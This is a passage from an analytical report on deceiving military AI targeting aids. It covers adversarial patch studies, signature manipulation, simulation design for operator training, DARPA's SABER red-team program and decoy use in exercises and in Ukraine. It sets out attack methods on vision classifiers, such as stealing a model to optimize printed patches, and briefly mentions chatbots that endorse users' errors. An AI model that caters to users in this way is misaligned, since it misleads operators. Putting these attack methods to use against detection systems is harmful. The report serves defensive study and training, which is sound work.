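Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report much stronger effects on real cars, filmed from a height of about 40 meters and from a drone at about 60 meters. In a side street, a patch on the roof cut the detector's score to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. In a car park, the score fell to between 21 and 75 percent. Strips placed around the car worked best in computer tests, but in the street they cut the score only to 43 and 75 percent. Small placement errors and changes of viewpoint may have weakened their effect.

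These figures support RAND's critics less than they seem to. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the results probably aren't a new confirmation. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector. The physical results include no comparison with an ordinary poster, and in the computer tests even a random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 29 percent. A lower score also doesn't always keep the detector from reporting the car. If a car normally scores 0.90 and the reporting threshold is 0.26, cutting the score to a quarter hides the car, but cutting it to three quarters leaves it at 0.68, well above the threshold.

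Shrestha and colleagues tested their own decals on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, of which 21 matched heights within the range of their simulation, and the decal hid the vehicle in none of the 21. It succeeded only in one of the closest photographs, which the researchers excluded because it corresponded to a height below the simulated range. The simulation had suggested a success rate of about 12 percent, and this result does not rule out that rate. With no successes in 21 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 13 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and a true rate of 12 percent would produce 21 failures in a row about 7 percent of the time.

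Ground-level attacks do better, though at very short distances. Cao and colleagues drove toward a person holding a printed patch at about 7 kilometers per hour, starting 20 meters away. The detector's longest complete miss lasted between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds with three older patches, and 2.30 seconds with their own, during roughly the last four meters. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people wearing its patch became invisible to a detector. However, its measured tests covered only angles up to 30 degrees to either side and distances of 0.5 to 1.5 meters, and a targeting drone would rarely be that close.

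RAND's word "ineffective" is therefore too strong as a general rule, because a patch can weaken a known detector from tens of meters away. But the later tests went no higher than about 60 meters, and RAND filmed mostly from twice that height, so they don't overturn its result at that distance. The argument about easier methods also still stands, because the later researchers compared their patches with plain or random patterns, not with nets and dummies. Operators will probably meet cheap decoys and ordinary camouflage more often than optimized patches. That could change if opponents obtain the aid's software or if small, low-flying drones do more of the searching.

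### Whether people notice a patch

A person may not catch a patch that fools a classifier. Many patches are garish, but some are designed to be hard for people to see. Dutta and Zhang tested both an existing method and their own, which makes changes where human eyes are least sensitive to them. Their 28 participants had machine-learning backgrounds, and 82 percent already knew about adversarial examples. Each participant saw 20 pairs of images, each with an original and an altered version, and said whether one, the other, both or neither had been altered. Half the pairs used each method. Participants identified 94.5 percent of the patches made with the existing method, but only 4.2 percent of those made with the new one. Random answers would have been right about 25 percent of the time, so participants mostly mistook the images altered with the new method for clean ones.

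Unlike an operator, the participants knew that some images were altered, understood the technique and had the original for comparison. The 94.5 percent is therefore an optimistic estimate of what an operator would notice, and the 4.2 percent shows that expertise does not guarantee detection.

But invisible patches like these would be hard to use on a tank. The researchers computed a separate patch for each photograph, and it covered 14 percent of the image. A pattern on a vehicle has to work after printing, at a distance and in changing light, and these conditions tend to erase differences faint enough to be hard to see. Printed versions still fooled the classifier in 70 percent of tests, but the 28 participants judged digital images, so the study doesn't show that a printed patch can fool a classifier and remain invisible to people. The claim that people can see such attacks may often be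 right for vehicles seen from the air.

Even so, an operator who sees a patch may not recognize it as a deception. From 60 meters up, a brightly colored board may look like cargo or a tarpaulin, and an operator who has never learned what patches are for has no reason to connect it with a missing detection box. Training could plausibly teach operators to make that connection.

Images altered to fool a classifier can also slightly influence human judgment. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues published experiments in *Nature Communications* in which people compared two subtly altered versions of the same picture. When asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat, people were more likely than chance to choose the version altered to make a computer model answer "cat", even when the picture showed something else. The effect was small, the question forced people to choose, and they weren't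 mistaking the object in the picture for a cat. But an operator who is already unsure about a few blurred pixels might be influenced in a similar way.

Software that searches for patches is not yet a reliable defense. Cao and colleagues tested one such program on five sets of images. It scored 99 out of 100 for accuracy on the set its developers had trained it on, but only between 43 and 58 on four sets of high-resolution street images. Dutta and Zhang's patches still fooled the classifier in 79 to 100 percent of cases after each of six defenses had processed the images.

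### Altered signatures

A patch exploits a difference between how a model and a person process the same picture. Signature manipulation changes what the sensor measures, so it may fool both. If a Gerbera's radar echo matches that of an armed Shahed, a perfect classifier and an expert looking at the echo can both be wrong. Better software won't help much if the data contain nothing that distinguishes the two drones.

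The operator then has to find something the opponent did not alter. The same sensor may have recorded it, such as a speed or route that doesn't fit the label, or the operator may need another sensor. A camera close enough to measure the drone might show that it is too small for its echo. Conversely, an insulating cover might hide a warm engine from a thermal camera but leave the vehicle visible to an ordinary one.

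A second sensor helps most if the opponent has to fool it separately. Some detectors combine visible and infrared images in one model, and *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on them that exploits misalignment between the two images of an object. Combining the sensors may give an opponent a single model to fool, whereas an operator who sees the images side by side can notice that they disagree. The physical patch tests described above all used ordinary cameras, so their success rates don't apply to infrared or radar imagery.

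### Why a confidence score does not reveal deception

Operators cannot count on a low score to reveal deception, because the score comes from the same calculation that the opponent has manipulated. When Dutta and Zhang made classifiers label photographs as a toaster, the computer adjusted each patch until the "toaster" score reached 0.9 or the attempts ran out. The successful patches had an average score of 0.84. In signal detection theory, a score is useful evidence of deception only if deceived and honest cases tend to produce different scores. An opponent who can influence the score has good reason to make them alike, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1.

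A hidden target may have no score on the screen. In examples from Shrestha and colleagues, vehicles' scores fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just below the reporting threshold of 0.5. If an operator could temporarily lower the threshold for a suspicious area, the boxes around such vehicles would reappear, along with more false ones. A stronger attack would push the scores too low for this to help.

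A classifier's confidence scores can be misleading even when no one is trying to fool it. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported on an experimental U.S. Air Force program for recognizing missiles. The program made errors because its developers had trained it on data showing a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on data showing several missiles from nearly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence scores put its accuracy at 90 percent.

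Developers can calibrate a classifier by adjusting its scores so that, for example, reports scored 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time. The calibrated scores are reliable only for cases like those used in the calibration. A new viewing angle or an opponent's deliberate deception can make these scores inaccurate. Operators who learn to trust high scores and question low ones may therefore get better at catching ordinary errors but no better at catching deception.

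### What an operator can check

The table lists cues that follow from how each deception works. The technical tests did not measure how often operators notice these cues. An opponent who knows the list can fake or remove some.

| Deception | Effect on the aid | Visible cue | Second source that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy vehicle | Reports a target that isn't there | No tracks; same pose for days; no supporting vehicles | Thermal camera, radar image or earlier pictures of the same place |
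| Net or blending paint | Reports nothing, or gives a low score | Tracks that stop abruptly; straight edges or shadows | Thermal camera, radar or pictures from before the vehicle was hidden |
| Optimized pattern over the whole vehicle | Reports nothing, or gives the wrong label | A vehicle in plain view with no box or an absurd label | A detector of a different design, or a person searching the raw image |
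| Adversarial patch | Reports nothing, or gives the wrong label | An odd colored panel; a box that comes and goes as the camera moves; sometimes nothing | A view from another angle or height, or a detector of a different design |
| Amplified signature | Reports a false target, or labels a small object as a larger one | Often none in the altered signal; perhaps an unlikely speed or route | A different kind of sensor, such as a camera to check a radar echo |
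| Suppressed signature | Reports nothing | Often none in the altered signal | A sensor that measures something the opponent did not suppress |

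## How an opposing force can play these deceptions in a simulation

A physical inflatable tank is naturally cold and leaves no tracks. In a simulation, someone has to set up the decoy's low temperature, the lack of tracks and the targeting aid's mistake separately, and leaving any of them out changes what the trainee can learn.

### Three ways to make the aid wrong

The simplest method is for the instructor to script the aid's output. For example, the instructor decides beforehand that at 10:14 a box labeled "tank," with a score of 0.84, will appear over a certain field. No classifier runs, every trainee gets the same case, and the instructor knows the right answer. But if the picture under the box is the simulator's standard tank, it looks the same as a real target, and the trainee can catch the decoy only by rejecting tanks in general, which teaches blanket distrust. Even if the picture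 shows a proper dummy, the instructor has to guess which objects would fool a classifier and will probably choose ones that would fool a person. Trainees may also learn the instructor's habits, for example that a false box tends to follow a quiet spell.

A statistical model replaces the script with probabilities. The designer sets how often the aid errs when a given deception is present, and the computer draws a random number to decide each case. The designer could start with the rates that Shrestha and colleagues found for their simulated decal at different heights. Trainees could then see over hundreds of cases how the aid's reliability changes with height.

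If the simulation makes a new random draw for every frame of video, a vehicle with a 70 percent chance of being missed has only a 3 percent chance (0.7¹⁰) of staying hidden for ten frames. A box would flicker on almost at once, and trainees would learn to wait for the flicker. A real classifier gets nearly the same picture in consecutive frames and tends to repeat its mistake, so one draw should cover several seconds. The aid also needs to make ordinary errors when no opponent is deceiving it, or trainees will learn to treat every mistake as proof of an enemy. Crude and excellent dummies need different error rates, or the aid's errors will be unrelated to what the trainee can see.

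The most realistic method is to run the real classifier on a simulated scene that contains the decoy or patch. The error then has the same kind of cause as in the field, and the trainee can inspect the picture that produced it. Researchers who study self-driving cars already work this way, often in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put an adversarial patch on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. *ALLUDE* (2026) is a system for varying the attacked object, the detector, the camera's path and the weather. An exercise could do the same with a drone's camera over a simulated wood. A particular decoy may not fool the classifier, so instructors would have to run each scene beforehand and keep the ones that work.

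A classifier trained on photographs may do badly on computer graphics even without an opponent. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that two common detectors performed worse on images from the CARLA driving simulator than on real ones, and that random patches also caused some errors. Trainees would have good reason to distrust such a classifier, but that distrust would be misplaced if they carried it over to the better one in the field. Developers could retrain the classifier on simulated images, but the retrained copy might be vulnerable to different deceptions than the original.

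Trainees can also learn to spot patches by flaws in how the simulator draws them. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) considered modeling how CARLA's lighting changes a patch's colors, but instead switched the lighting off for the patch and made it emit its own colors. This is reasonable in a test of driving software. But a person would see a board that stays equally bright in shade and at dusk, and would soon learn to find patches by their glow. Instructors can check whether trainees have learned this flaw by drawing harmless boards and tarpaulins the same way and seeing if trainees reject those too.

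*AdvScene* (2026) notes that simulator scenes are handmade and may not match any real site. To reduce this problem, it reconstructs real places from photographs, which still lets researchers control the test. A unit could photograph its own training area, with real dummies in it, and build an exercise from the pictures.

### Fair cues across sensors

A cue is fair if the simulated sensor shows it exactly where the real sensor would. Suppose a dummy tank looks real on camera but would be cold in infrared. If the thermal simulator gives it a real tank's heat, the trainee loses a cue that would exist in the field. If the simulator makes every dummy cold and every real tank hot, the cue becomes far too reliable.

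Real tanks cool down. The difference between an engine's temperature and that of its surroundings shrinks roughly as

ΔT(*t*) = ΔT₀ e^(−*t*/τ)

where ΔT₀ is the difference when the engine stops, *t* is the time since then and τ describes how slowly the vehicle cools. If ΔT₀ is 50 degrees Celsius and τ is two hours, the difference is about 18 degrees after two hours and 2.5 degrees after six. Trainees who have met only hot tanks will reject one that has stood overnight.

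The way exercises connect their simulators can make this worse. Many use a standard called Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), in which each simulator sends the others messages about its vehicles. In the version described by JDBE's *DIS Data Dictionary*, a land vehicle's appearance record has one bit for whether its engine is running, one for whether it is concealed and two for its type of camouflage. One bit can't distinguish an engine that stopped five minutes ago from one that stopped yesterday, so the thermal simulator itself needs to track when the engine stopped.

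SISO's *DIS Plain and Simple* (2013), a guide from the body that maintains the standard, explains that the receiving application determines how it perceives other entities. This matters when the opposing force alters a signature, for example by flying a Gerbera disguised as a Shahed on radar. If its simulator reports the type as Gerbera, a radar simulator that looks up echoes by type may draw a small one, and the deception fails. If it reports the type as Shahed, the camera simulator may draw a Shahed too, which removes the cue that could expose the deception. The message that JDBE describes also has an "Alternative Entity Type" field, which might carry the disguise, but each sensor's software would have to use the right field. Organizers should therefore view every deception through every simulated sensor before the exercise starts.

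The table lists what each sensor's model has to include.

| Deception | Camera | Thermal camera | Radar | Radio receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Shape and seams at the sensor's real resolution; shadow; tracks or their absence | A thin skin that warms and cools faster than steel; the position of any heater | The echo of the actual material, including any reflectors | Silence, or imitation traffic, where a real unit would transmit |
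| Camouflage | Net or paint, the vehicle's shadow, tracks leading in | Heat that escapes through or around the net | How much the net blocks or scatters the beam | The crew's usual transmissions, unless they stop |
| Adversarial patch | Printed colors, glare, blur and video compression | A panel with its own temperature, covering part of the roof | Usually little change for a thin, nonmetallic board | No change |
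| Signature manipulation | The object's true size and shape | Heat that the opponent added or blocked | An echo that varies with direction, and the object's true speed and route | The altered signal, from the transmitter's true position |

Some of these deceptions are difficult to model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes a tool built specifically to evaluate camouflage, concealment and deception. It covers visible light through thermal infrared (0.4 to 14 micrometers), so one model of an object could supply both visible and thermal images. But the survey finds that most tools rely on ordinary graphics programs and produce scenes that look animated. Simulating sensors that record many narrow bands of color also requires measurements of each paint. *Calibrated Vehicle Paint Signatures for Simulating Hyperspectral Imagery* (2020) reports that a leading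 simulator had fewer than ten vehicle paints, so the researchers flew a drone over a parking lot to measure more.

Radar simulators often leave out the surroundings, where an operator would find many of the best cues. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a simulation that models the radar accurately and the vehicles approximately, but deliberately does not model the environment faithfully, because a force would not know it in advance. This approach suits training a classifier to cope with unfamiliar ground, but an operator needs to see surrounding details such as tracks and fuel trucks.

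The same simulator can produce separate images of a vehicle's echo and its radar shadow, the area behind it that the beam doesn't reach. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) used it to make 21,600 such pairs from models of ten military vehicles. In an exercise, this could give operators a subtle but fair cue, since a fabric dummy with metal reflectors inside might return a strong echo but cast a weak shadow. Measurements of real dummies would be needed to check this. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on simulated radar images do not generalize well to real ones, and people trained on such images could have the same trouble.

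### An opposing force that adapts

A script contains only the deceptions its writers thought of, and a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University suggests that they can miss many. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes the wargame, in which a Blue team planned the defenses of a drone swarm that guards a base under one person's supervision. A Red team that knew little about the system's design planned attacks on it. Red came up with 21 attacks. Blue had not anticipated 11 of them, and the researchers rated 10 as at least partly successful.

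Red's plan to disguise its troops as friendly forces failed because Blue's system identified friendly forces by coded tags. Red also planned to exploit the fact that the drones left their route to investigate anything ambiguous. It would create ambiguous signatures in one place to draw a drone away from the real threat in another, and Blue had no defense against this. The researchers left open whether an adversarial patch would work until someone could test it in practice. The wargame seems to have compared plans rather than flown drones, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work, but the wargame is better evidence that a defender's own list of attacks is incomplete.

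An adaptive opposing force also learns which decoys worked. Suppose it puts out ten plain inflatables and ten with heaters, and the operators fire at two of the plain ones and seven of the heated ones. In the next round it will mostly use heaters, so a trainee who has learned that cold tanks are fakes can no longer rely on that rule, which would have kept working against a scripted force. Players can also mix real and false targets, for instance by parking a real tank among dummies and letting it cool until it resembles them.

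The opposing force should know only what a real enemy could find out. It can see a missile hit a dummy, but if a dummy draws no fire, the force can't tell whether the aid failed to report it, the operator rejected it or the unit had no missile to spare. If instructors share the operator's screen with the opposing force, they make that force stronger than any real enemy is likely to be.

The opposing force can also save its best decoy for when the operator is busiest. Red's plans in the Carnegie Mellon wargame included flooding the human with alerts from several drones and attacking while the sensors were degraded. If 30 reports arrive in ten minutes and checking a second sensor takes 45 seconds, an operator can check at most 13 of them. But some busy periods should contain no deception. Otherwise trainees may learn that a burst of alerts means deception, and instructors won't be able to tell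 whether an operator missed a decoy because it was too convincing or because they were too busy.

Software may be able to play the opposing force. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes an online wargaming tournament that the U.S. Marine Corps planned for December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, in which people play against an AI. The Marine Corps says the AI follows no script and adjusts its strategy to its opponent's moves. The games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups, but the announcement doesn't mention decoys or targeting aids. An AI that is good at moving ships might be unable to work out how to heat a dummy convincingly, so human players may still have to design the deceptions.

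### DARPA's SABER program

The U.S. military is also building a professional red team to attack its own battlefield AI, through a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to the program's web page, *SABER*, researchers have usually tested attacks on AI with far more control than a battlefield would allow. Nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks of using AI systems in war "remain largely unknown."

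DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a red team that combines physical objects, digital attacks on the model, intrusion into computer networks and electronic warfare. Laboratory attackers can often edit a model's input directly and read its internal numbers, but an attacker in the field first has to get hold of the model. The red team might, for example, break into a network to copy the model, use the copy to optimize a patch, print the patch on glare-resistant material and disturb a second sensor with a transmitter. The program manager's presentation to bidders, also titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), states that no earlier work had coupled all four methods.

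In the first of two exercises, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle, which will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, lidar (a laser rangefinder that maps its surroundings) and radar. In the second, it tries to make autonomous helicopter-type drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strike. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine.

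DARPA scores the red team with a measure of effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the θ weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, with a *T* of 0.4 and a *C* of 0.3, the score is 2.5. If a better attack cuts the speed to 30 percent of normal with the same *T* and *C*, the score rises to 3.0. This 20 percent improvement meets DARPA's target for the sixth month of each exercise.

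The program lasts 24 months, including four months of preparation before the ground exercise. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks government contracts, lists a SABER contract that began on February 1, 2026. If the program began then too, the first three experiments with the ground vehicle were due in June, August and November 2026, and the drone exercise should begin in March 2027. In May 2026 Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

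SABER tests systems and does not train operators, but DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team's effectiveness will depend partly on degrading the decisions of a human who supervises the system. However, the published measure does not count the correct outputs that the supervisor rejects. A red team could therefore score well by making the supervisor distrust everything, and the score would not show how it had succeeded.

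A training exercise could still borrow several of the DARPA program's methods. DARPA plans to vary how much the red team knows about the system and how conspicuous its attacks are, and requires the team to consider several sensors. The team learns from each trial but does not exchange information with the defenders. A limit on time and money, as in the ARTE formula, would also keep an opposing force from heating every dummy and laying tracks behind each one. Some of these methods may reach trainers directly, since SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists parts of the Army's office for simulation and training among the program's partners.

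### What to record for the debriefing

A debriefing needs three records of every case, all timed by the same clock: what was really there, what the aid reported, and what the operator checked before deciding. The first record has to include anything that could mislead an observer, such as when a real tank's engine stopped. The second should include the aid's label, score and threshold, even when the score was too low to appear on the screen. The third should include each zoom, each sensor view and how long it stayed open, the operator's decision, and how suspicious the operator said the case looked.

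In an exercise with linked simulators, the log should include the pictures the operator saw as well as the network messages. The messages record where a vehicle was, but each simulator draws the vehicle in its own way. Without the pictures, an instructor may blame an operator for ignoring a cold engine that the thermal simulator had drawn as warm.

The record must also show whether the deception caused each error. If the aid misses a tank with a patch on its roof, it might have missed the tank anyway. When the exercise uses a real classifier, instructors can rerun it on the same scene, once without the patch and once with a plain board of the same size in its place. If the aid finds the tank in both reruns, the patch's pattern caused the error. If it misses the tank even with nothing on the roof, the case was an ordinary error. This comparison takes little effort in a simulation but is almost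 impossible to make in the field.

Recording what the operator checked helps distinguish recognition from luck. An operator who rejects a dummy after comparing its radar and camera images has probably recognized the deception, but one who rejects it in two seconds may be rejecting everything. Harper reports that players in the Marine Corps tournament can discuss their game data with a large language model to find their strengths and weaknesses. A similar tool could help an operator look for patterns across many cases, but it could include the operator's checks only if the simulator had logged them.

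### A vignette

In this invented exercise, an operator has 40 minutes to find rocket launchers around a village, using an aid that reports anything with a score of at least 0.5. The operator can open camera, thermal and radar images. The real classifier runs on prepared scenes for the four main cases, and a statistical model generates the background reports.

In an earlier round, the operators fired a missile at the opposing force's one heated inflatable but did not fire at its plain ones, so the opposing force guesses that they check for heat. This time it puts a plain inflatable in an open field, where the operator will find it first and conclude that the heat check works. It leaves a real launcher beside a barn for nine hours, so that the engine cools to about half a degree above its surroundings. It saves its only heater for a second inflatable and sends a wave of cheap drones to keep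 the operator busy when that inflatable comes into view. Another real launcher stands at the edge of a wood with an adversarial patch on its roof.

| Minute | What was there | The aid's output | What the operator opened | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Plain inflatable | "Launcher," 0.81 | Thermal image, 14 seconds | Rejected |
| 14 | Real launcher, cold | "Launcher," 0.77 | Thermal image, 9 seconds | Rejected |
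| 23 | Heated inflatable | "Launcher," 0.84 | Nothing further | Accepted after 6 seconds |
| 31 | Real launcher with a patch | No box; hidden score 0.31 | Nothing further | Moved on |

The instructor starts the debriefing by showing minutes 6 and 14 side by side. The operator made the same check both times, got the same answer and was right only once. The radar image, which the operator never opened, showed a solid shadow behind the real launcher and almost none behind the dummy. A camera image from the previous evening also showed the real launcher driving up to the barn.

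At minute 23, nine other reports had arrived within three minutes. The replay shows that the heater had warmed the middle of the dummy, but a real launcher of that type has its engine under the cab. The operator could have spotted the difference with a quick look at the thermal image, but not with the usual check of whether the object was warm.

The instructor reruns the classifier on minute 31. The launcher scores 0.72 without the patch and 0.68 with a plain board in its place, so the patch's pattern caused the miss. Wheel tracks leading into the trees had been on the screen for 40 seconds. The operator says they looked like a farmer's, which is a fair answer, and the instructor shows pictures of tractor tracks for comparison.

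The operator caught one of three deceptions and wrongly rejected a real launcher. Four cases are far too few to calculate d′, but it is clear from the log that the operator was relying on one rule. The opposing force can't see the log and knows only that a missile hit the heated dummy, so it asks for more heaters.

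## What exercises and the war in Ukraine show

The Chinese military has tried decoys against AI-assisted targeting in an exercise at Zhurihe, a training base in the Gobi Desert. One force, Blue, fired at night on the artillery of another, Red, and seemed to destroy it in waves. Blue then began moving its guns to avoid return fire, but the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander later explained that he had spread decoy guns over the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had mistaken these for real targets, and Blue had revealed its positions by firing at them. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes the exercise but does not date it.

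Blue was the opposing force. According to T2COM (2026), the U.S. Army's training command, China calls its simulated enemy Blue because its own military grew out of the Red Army. The trainees at Zhurihe were therefore practicing deception, and those who needed to recognize it were only playing the enemy.

Blue's losses don't show how many decoys it mistook for real guns, because a battery gives away its position whether it fires at a dummy or a real gun. If Blue had 20 batteries and lost 11, all 11 might have fired at decoys, or most of them might have hit real guns before Red hit back. Defense One doesn't report how many decoys Red used or how many real guns Blue didn't fire at. It is also unclear whether a classifier mislabeled the decoys or the imitated signals would have fooled any crew, with or without AI, and nobody seems to have repeated the battle without the targeting aid to find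 out.

Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015) describes exercises in which Zhurihe's controllers told Blue where the visiting forces were. Only one visiting brigade beat Blue in 2014, and it suffered 50 percent casualties. The decoys could hardly have worked if the controllers had told Blue where Red's guns were, so Blue probably had to find its own targets this time. If victories over Blue are still rare, this one may also have become known because it was unusual.

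### Chinese drills and plans for catching deception

A drill by a Chinese air force drone regiment comes closer to recognition training. In August 2023, according to Defense One, the regiment added "real and fake targets" to its practice in finding hidden targets, so pilots had to tell decoys from real targets. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described training by what may be the same regiment, in which operators far from the airfield flew an armed GJ-2 drone and had to find, identify and attack several targets in one sortie. That article doesn't mention fake targets, and neither account mentions a targeting aid or gives any results. If the pilots saw only raw video, they were learning to recognize decoys but not to judge software's output.

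In April 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that commanders can become dependent on AI and amplify the biases in its training data. According to Defense One, it proposed adding deception to simulations and holding war games with people and machines, so that operators practice spotting and overruling bad advice. A later commentary added that instructors should be able to see when and why officers override a wrong algorithm.

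Instructors would also need to count how often officers override the targeting system when it is correct. Defense One's summary mentions no such count, and without it the training could reward officers for distrusting the system even when it is correct.

There is no published evidence that Chinese units have carried out the proposal. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, *PLA Daily* is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces, rather than an independent professional journal. Its articles are better evidence of what the leadership wants officers to think about than of what officers do. China does have many opposing forces that could run such exercises. T2COM describes a large expansion of these forces that began in 2014 and reportedly reaches down to the platoon in some cases.

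The South China Morning Post reported in June 2026 that *PLA Daily* had since raised a different worry about military AI, which is that models cater to their users' preferences and may endorse even blatant errors. This doesn't apply to a classifier that only labels images, but if an army puts a chatbot between the classifier and the operator, the chatbot might agree with an operator who wrongly suspects a decoy, making unjustified distrust harder to correct.

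A report on 81.cn (2021), the Chinese military's website, describes a crew that hid its gun under a camouflage frame designed by a sergeant in its brigade. The frame had worked in a large exercise four years earlier and in every test since, because the assessors' drone took ordinary photographs. Then the assessors used an infrared camera, and the engine showed through the net. The crew experimented for a month before it passed. Its leader, Zhao Zhi, wondered whether they would have kept using the frame indefinitely without that test. Operators who practice only against decoys built for an ordinary camera could become overconfident in the same way.

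### American units mostly practice deceiving

At the National Training Center in California, the opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, also does much of the searching. Dolan, who trains battalion intelligence staff at the center, describes its method in *Like Moths to a False Flame* (2025). The regiment first picks up radio signals from the visiting unit's command posts, including the weak, constant transmissions of a system that shares vehicles' locations. Soldiers commonly assume that nobody can detect these transmissions. A drone then checks each site, staying only long enough to confirm the target. A targeting cell passes confirmed targets to the artillery.

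Dolan recommends that visiting units build a false command post to suit this sequence. It needs working radios to attract the drone, and vehicles, tents and antennas to convince whoever watches the drone's video. Soldiers can make a dummy generator warm by piping a truck's exhaust through it. They should then withdraw and operate the radios by wire from several hundred meters away. An observer might still notice that nobody walks between the tents, even though the radios are busy and the generator is warm.

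He also suggests placing air defenses near the false post to shoot down drones sent to check it. The enemy may conclude that such a well-defended site must be real and fire without confirming it. Training should therefore include some decoys that the opposing force defends, or operators may learn to treat the loss of a drone as proof that they have found something valuable.

This trains the visiting unit to deceive. The opposing force's analysts at the center would be the ones practicing how to recognize deception, and they face new visitors at every rotation. They could be a useful source of data, because the visitors can reveal afterwards which command posts were real. The center could then calculate how many false ones its analysts accepted and how many real ones they dismissed. But perhaps few units are giving the analysts this practice, since Dolan calls the available methods of deception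 "unexercised."

American writers are asking for more training in how to deceive an enemy. *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Turner Shaw, a cavalry troop commander in Alaska, calls on the Army to teach deception to squads, platoons and companies. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar appeal to commanders from company to brigade level. Soldiers trained this way would make better opposing forces, but they wouldn't automatically become good at noticing when an enemy deceives them.

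Shaw's examples include some evidence of how the deceived side responded. In Alaska, his soldiers left radios transmitting in empty areas, put heated tents beside them and made false snowmobile trails around the tents. The opposing force detected the signals and sent a reconnaissance drone, whose operator saw the heat and the trails and confirmed the target. Checking the radio signal with a camera did not expose the deception, because Shaw's soldiers had prepared false evidence for both sensors. However, the opposing force launched attack drones only occasionally, and Shaw doesn't explain whether its operators rejected the tents the other times or had another reason not to attack.

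In an exercise in Finland, dummy anti-tank mines stopped the lead tanks of a Finnish force. After clearing them, the Finns advanced less cautiously and drove into real minefields. They seem to have become more willing to dismiss signs of mines without getting better at telling real ones from dummies. This is one of the few published examples of an exercise in which deception led its victims to reject something real. However, it is a single anecdote from the winning side, and the exercise involved no targeting aid.

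Shaw was once on the opposing force at another American training center, where three of his soldiers made a fake bomb from a painted air tank and some wires. It held up a convoy for more than 12 hours while the trainees waited for a bomb-disposal team. This time the trainees had to judge whether something was fake. They followed standard procedure, which is probably right when a mistake could kill people. Marking them down for falling for the fake could have taught them a dangerous habit.

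The deceived side rarely confirms that a deception worked. Shaw gives one example, in which his brigade imitated its own command post with decoys and radio emitters. A team from the Army's space and missile defense command later confirmed that it had identified the false post and was ready to jam it. The brigade's real post had used misleading names for its Wi-Fi devices and went unnoticed. For most such tricks, the only evidence is the deceiver's impression, and Shaw writes that the Army has no formal process for measuring how well they work. His article may also leave out failures.

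U.S. doctrine gives trainers little reason to record how deception affected the software. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, quote its principle that deception should target the thinking of an enemy decision maker. The enemy's surveillance system is normally just a way to get information to that person. An exercise built on this principle can show that a commander believed a false story without showing whether a classifier had mislabeled anything. Ryan and Singer also count the machines that people rely on as possible targets.

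They also found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine explored deception. They quote a 2003 RAND report that judged the scientific literature on animal deception richer and more rigorous than the literature on military deception. At least one American proposal, published in Defense One, addresses recognition. It recommends giving opposing forces AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment and putting real and fake targets into every major exercise. Unlike DARPA's SABER program, which tests systems, this would give operators practice, but the proposal doesn't include a way to measure what they learn.

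### Decoys in Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has launched unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones as decoys alongside armed Shaheds in Ukraine. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up 50 percent of these swarms. He also links to an article in which Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, put their share at about 40 percent. Neither figure is likely to be exact, because the decoys resemble Shaheds on radar. Their share probably has to be estimated from wreckage or close-range pictures, and neither may be available for many drones.

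According to Maurin, these decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Ukraine responded by developing cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, which reduce the damage decoys do even if operators never learn to recognize them.

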